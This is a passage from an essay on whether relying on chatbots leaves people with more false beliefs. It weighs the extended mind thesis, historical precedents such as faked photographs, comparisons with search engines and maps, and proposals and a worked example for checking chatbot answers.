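- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They consider it arguable whether the fourth feature is required, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They would be much less inclined to say Otto believed something if he had looked it up in a book just once. They leave open whether a person's mind could be spread across the internet. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats this as a matter of degree, with Otto's notebook near the top of the scale and a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days much lower.

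The theory also implies that a person whose external memory contains errors has false beliefs as well as true ones. Clark and Chalmers describe Twin Otto, who is just like Otto except that he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. On their view, he has that false belief even while the notebook is shut. If a chatbot counted as part of its user's memory in the same way, and would answer 90% of a million questions correctly, the user would have 900,000 true beliefs and 100,000 false ones before asking anything.

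If people knew whatever information was within their reach, everyone with the same chatbot would also believe much the same things. Lena, who has never asked about tides, would have nearly all of Tomas's true beliefs about them. People who worry about knowledgeability want to know how Lena and Tomas differ, so it makes more sense to count information within reach as part of the stock of knowledge, but to say a person knows it only once they have taken it in.

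Clark has since applied the theory to generative AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), he, Smart and Clowes argue that it fits well with language models that fetch documents before they answer. One of their examples is Digital Andy, a chatbot that draws on philosophical material stored outside the model, rather as Otto draws on his notebook. Because the chatbot is in Otto's position, the example doesn't settle whether a chatbot can serve as a person's notebook.

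*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that a chatbot does not meet the original conditions if people use it well. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but a sensible user should not accept a model's output automatically, so the model is "consulted, not extended". A less careful user who accepts the output automatically does meet that condition, but accepts the model's errors too.

Another objection is that a chatbot composes a new answer each time. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that Clark and Chalmers's conditions seem to suit fixed things a person always carries. Otto's notebook contains an address before he opens it, but Oskar might hear 1920, 1911 or 1934 depending on how he words his question about the chapel. There is therefore no particular year he could already have believed.

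This objection is weaker for Priya, who would get 1920 however she asked. Human memory isn't fixed either, since people often tell the same story differently from year to year. The fourth condition rules out Priya's case more clearly, because she had never accepted the date before. Dropping that condition would mean that anyone with a phone already believes almost every well-known fact, which is hard to accept. A saved conversation comes closer to Otto's notebook, since the user has read the answer, believed it and kept it.

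### The argument from precedent

Many people answer worries about AI by pointing to earlier worries that now look silly. Komninou (2026), in *We've Been Here Before*, begins with the complaint about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People feared that writing, search engines and digital maps would make them know less.
2. Those fears were exaggerated.
3. Chatbots are similar to those technologies in the ways that matter.

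Conclusion: the fear that chatbots will make people know less is probably exaggerated too.

The first premise is true. The second is true of the broadest fears, such as a general decline of the mind, but people do remember less of what they expect to find again and learn less about streets when a device guides them. Komninou grants that the complaint in the *Phaedrus* was "not entirely wrong", since people do rely on written records instead of memory, but leaves open whether that is a loss. Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* classes the joke that we know about the complaint only because Plato wrote it down as a *tu quoque* ("you too") fallacy, because a person can use writing and still be right that it weakens memory.

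Writers who want to show that fears about technology are overblown also pick examples that favour their conclusion, choosing fears that came to little. Some people feared leaded petrol, and they were right. Learning how often such warnings are exaggerated would require collecting all the warnings of a given period, including those that came true, and nobody in this debate seems to have done that.

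Habgood-Coote makes a more careful version of the argument, though about deepfakes rather than chatbots. He criticises what he calls the "epistemic apocalypse" narrative, which holds that fake videos are an unprecedented threat to knowledge and that only technology can save us. But in 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold "spirit" photographs made by exposing a plate more than once, a New York newspaper asked who could ever trust a photograph again. In 1985 a magazine put a doctored UFO photograph on its cover and announced that digital retouching was the end of photography as evidence. In a Marketplace interview, *Should we worry about deepfakes and an epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he said that talk of fake news and "post-truth" around 2017 had also come to resemble a moral panic. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* adds that the collapse that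 seemed imminent in 2018 did not happen.

But people had reason to worry about faked photographs. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert faked pictures of its supposed atrocities by photographing actors and pasting other people's heads onto them. From the 1840s until the 1880s, most photographs in illustrated newspapers were hand-made copies, many of them embellished, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote explains that this changed when journalists, and then news photographers, made accuracy part of their professional identity. The word "fake", which had been a neutral term for a technique, became an insult.

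So photographs became more trustworthy partly because people objected to the fakes and changed how they worked. This precedent gives some reason to think societies can cope with a new source of error, but not that they will do so without trying. Habgood-Coote says he is not trying to show that deepfakes are no problem.

His history also includes an error that did not come from faking. Until the 1980s, manufacturers designed film and its processing to reproduce white skin accurately, so photographs regularly misrepresented people with darker skin. A rule against faking would not have corrected this. Chatbot errors are closer to this case than to faked photographs, because false answers come mostly from how companies build chatbots and seldom from anybody's wish to deceive.

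### Whether there is a fixed amount of thinking to do

Part of the fear about chatbots is that people who hand over some of their thinking will have less left to do. Masley's *The lump of cognition fallacy*, which credits its name to Louis Anslow of the Pessimists Archive, compares this to the "lump of labour" fallacy in economics, the mistaken idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for everyone else. In both cases, doing some of the work creates more to do. Someone who watches a film instead of making up a story leaves the plot, music and costumes to other people, and may come away with far more to think about.

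Masley also asks why people object when a friend asks a chatbot where to meet, when they have never worried about Google Maps replacing their thinking. He can cook more ambitious meals because he follows online recipes. But he thinks handing over one's thinking is bad in some cases, including homework, which builds knowledge a student will need later, and extremely important decisions for which one doesn't fully trust the helper.

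A reply, *Outsourcing thinking*, accepts that thinking does not run out but argues that it matters what people think about. Its writer had tried to learn jazz improvisation by practising it, but made no progress. A tutor explained that he would learn by playing existing tunes repeatedly until he knew them by heart. Similarly, dull administrative work on a project can teach a researcher things they need for its larger decisions. The two writers largely agree about when handing over thought is harmful, but the reply's writer sees many more such cases in everyday life.

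Neither of them addresses the argument about false answers. Someone could think more than ever after asking a chatbot about tides, but if the answer was wrong, much of that thinking would lead to further errors. Masley is protected from this because he has chatbots collect sources, then reads and checks the sources himself. It would be good if people used chatbots this way, but most readers of AI summaries never open a link.

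### Comparing chatbots with search engines and maps

Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that chatbots are similar to earlier tools in the ways that matter. At least five features matter to the worry about false beliefs, and the earlier tools differ on these from each other as well as from chatbots.

| | Spoken directions | Web search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does acting on a false answer reveal the error? | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
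| Can the user compare sources? | Hardly ever | Easily | With extra effort |
| Do other people see the same answer? | Usually | They can open the same pages | It can change with the wording and the day |
| What can people ask about? | Routes and places | Almost anything | Almost anything, and it also writes, translates and summarises |
| Who decides between conflicting sources? | The device | Mostly the user | Mostly the chatbot |

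A driver who takes a wrong turn soon finds out, as the motorists bound for Mildura did, but a person who learns the wrong year for a treaty may repeat it for forty years without anything going wrong. Some chatbot errors do show up in use, such as computer code that fails to run. The wrong year would have been just as hard to notice on a web page or in an almanac. In this respect chatbots are more like search engines and books than maps, so we can learn little about false dates from the record of digital maps.

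Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues' *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* reports the answers Google and ChatGPT gave in March 2023 when asked when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google highlighted the correct answer, 1503, while ChatGPT answered 1802. Users could check Google's answer against the other results on the same page, but ChatGPT users at the time had to look elsewhere. Chatbots now often supply links, so the difference is smaller.

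Still, a single answer appeals even to people who are sceptical of AI. In *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge*, Selker and Wu had people search for products with ChatGPT, Google or both. Even the sceptics found Google's lists slower and less compelling to work with.

In *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) argues that chatbots would be a poor way to find information even if they were reliable, because an instant answer cuts short the work of refining a question and seeing how different sources bear on it. She also suggests that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, since people will trust it more and may be less able to check the 5% it gets wrong.

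The point about trust is plausible, but the comparison leaves out the true beliefs people gain. Someone who believes a hundred answers from the better system gains 95 true beliefs and 5 false ones, while someone who rightly ignores the worse system gains none. The first person knows more unless each false belief offsets at least 19 true ones. Bender's warning applies more strongly to people who would otherwise have looked up the same things and withheld judgment on the doubtful ones.

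The older habit of using search engines may also be disappearing. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* says Google has moved from the search business to the "answer business". If search engines answer questions themselves, they become more like the chatbots replacing them, and comparisons between the two will show less difference.

**Correcting a shared answer.** Everyone who reads a public web page has a chance to catch its errors. Suppose one reader in a thousand would recognise the wrong year for a treaty and report it. If 10,000 people read the page, the chance that nobody reports the error is less than one in 20,000. If the same error appears in a private chatbot conversation, it has only one reader, so the chance that nobody reports it is 999 in 1,000.

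If the chatbot gives all 10,000 people the same wrong year, about ten of them will notice, and a developer who hears from them could correct it for everyone. But each person sees only their own copy of the answer, and someone who already knows the right year may not bother to report the mistake. Answers that vary are even harder to correct, because the developer may ask the same question and get the right year. Errors on web pages are easier to correct, at least on subjects with many knowledgeable readers. Gossip between friends is as private as a chat, and no developer can correct it.

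**The range of topics.** Someone who relies entirely on spoken directions may know little about their city's streets, but their knowledge of history or medicine doesn't suffer. A chatbot can make errors in any subject. Search engines cover just as wide a range, so the difference is how many kinds of task a single program performs. Heersmink and colleagues point out that a word processor helps people to write, while a chatbot can produce the whole text. Suppose Oskar asks one to find out when the chapel opened, summarise its history and write a leaflet for visitors. If it gets the year wrong, the mistake will pass into the leaflet, and he never has to look at a parish record, where he might have noticed it.

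People who use a chatbot may rely on it to choose between sources as well as to find them. Suppose a parish history gives 1911 as the year the chapel opened and the council's website gives 1920. A person who searches may see both years and realise that the date is uncertain, whereas a chatbot may simply answer 1920. Even if that is right, the user has no sign that the date was in doubt. According to Hardwig, a layperson should have no opinion when the best authorities disagree, but people can follow that advice only if they know about the disagreement.

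Search engines also do some judging, because they rank pages and most people look only at the first few. Encyclopedia editors settle disputes for readers too, though they can argue in public about how to do it. Chatbots differ in degree, but this difference bears more directly on premise 4 than the others do. People who search and find a conflict may leave the question open. On those questions, a confident chatbot answer can add a false belief without adding any truth that the person would otherwise have found.

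### Directions and maps of opinion

In *AI Is Not Your Friend*, an essay for The Atlantic, Caulfield (2025) criticizes chatbots that do the judging for their users, comparing their answers to turn-by-turn directions. Such directions leave many people unsure of a city's layout years after they move there, whereas a traditional map would have shown them how it fits together. Caulfield thinks this may be acceptable in traffic, where reading a paper map is dangerous, but not when people are trying to understand a subject.

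He calls the output of early chatbots "information smoothies", because the systems blended the world's knowledge into smooth text that nobody could trace to its sources. Newer systems can search and cite, so he proposes a rule for them, "no answers from nowhere". Under this rule, a chatbot asked about a business plan would describe how investors tend to assess such plans, link to where they say so, and mention cases in which investors were wrong. If asked to judge a haiku, it would explain how a formalist and an experimental poet might each see it, without giving its own opinion.

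This would help Oskar, who would learn that two sources give different years, but it would do little for Priya, who needs one date that no historian disputes. A survey of views can also mislead, since whoever compiles it decides which views to include and how much weight to give each. A chatbot that presented a fringe view of vaccines alongside the medical consensus, with a link for each, would technically follow Caulfield's rule. The rule works best where informed people disagree and the chatbot represents the balance of their views fairly.

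### What chatbots do better

In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates also complains that written words can't answer questions about what they mean and only repeat themselves. Books, maps and lists of search results have this limitation, but chatbots don't. Heersmink and colleagues list the ability to ask follow-up questions and to challenge a wrong premise among the differences between chatbots and search engines. If Lena doesn't see why high and low tides alternate, she can tell a chatbot which step she didn't follow and get another explanation, which a web page written for everybody can't provide.

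A chatbot can also correct a mistake in the question. Someone who searches for how the Treaty of Versailles ended the Second World War will get pages that match those words and may not notice that they concern the First. A chatbot can point out the mix-up before answering. Chatbots vary a lot in how often they do this, as the tests that put a false detail in each news question showed, and one that answers as if the mistake were true may strengthen the person's false belief.

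The conversations about conspiracy theories relied on the same ability, since the AI replied to each person's own reasons. This is an advantage over earlier tools for people who start with false beliefs, and premise 4 is least plausible for them. But the user has to keep asking, because someone who reads one reply and leaves is using the chatbot like an almanac.

### Making dependence safer

Most proposals for safer dependence have not yet been put into practice. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, want AI systems to demonstrate competence, give answers that people can check and refute, and show intellectual virtues. They also call for technical records of where information came from, and for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, presumably settings in which people continue to think without AI. They worry partly that future systems may reorganise archives as well as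 answer questions, and so affect which records people can still find. The records people would use to check an answer might then depend on AI too.

Habgood-Coote warns against treating a social problem as a purely technical one, as he thinks people do when they hope detection software will deal with deepfakes. He borrows the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's idea that anyone who relies on an instrument is really relying on the people who design, operate and maintain it. We can hold a thermometer's makers to a standard, even though we can't blame the thermometer itself. For chatbots, this would mean expecting companies to publish error rates by subject, keep a public list of corrections and answer for serious mistakes. News photography improved in roughly this way, although it took decades.

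Experiments support some designs. People got better at spotting wrong answers when the wording reflected the model's uncertainty, and colour-coded highlighting helped users of an AI search tool notice errors. A mathematics tutor that gave hints avoided the harm caused by one that gave solutions. Links alone have helped much less because few people open them. These were short trials of particular tools, and none shows that a population using the improved versions would have fewer false beliefs.

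There is less evidence about habits. On the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed, Caulfield has described using AI as a "co-reasoning" partner, a promising idea that needs testing. Writing down their own answers before searching stopped people from mistaking Google's knowledge for their own, and it would be easy to test whether this also works with chatbots.

People could also save their checking for questions that matter. Suppose someone asks a chatbot a hundred questions on which they had no opinion, and it is right 90% of the time. On ninety of the questions, a false belief does as much harm as one true belief does good, and on the other ten it does as much harm as nine true beliefs do good. A check catches nine errors in ten, and the person drops any answer that fails the check.

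| What the person checks | Score on the 90 minor questions | Score on the 10 important ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| The 10 important answers | 72 | 8.1 | 80.1 |
| All 100 answers | 80.1 | 8.1 | 88.2 |

Checking the ten important answers in a hundred does as much good as checking the other ninety, with a ninth of the work. Checking only the important answers fails when people don't know which questions are important. For example, someone might ask out of curiosity whether a houseplant is poisonous to dogs, not check the answer, and get a dog the following year.
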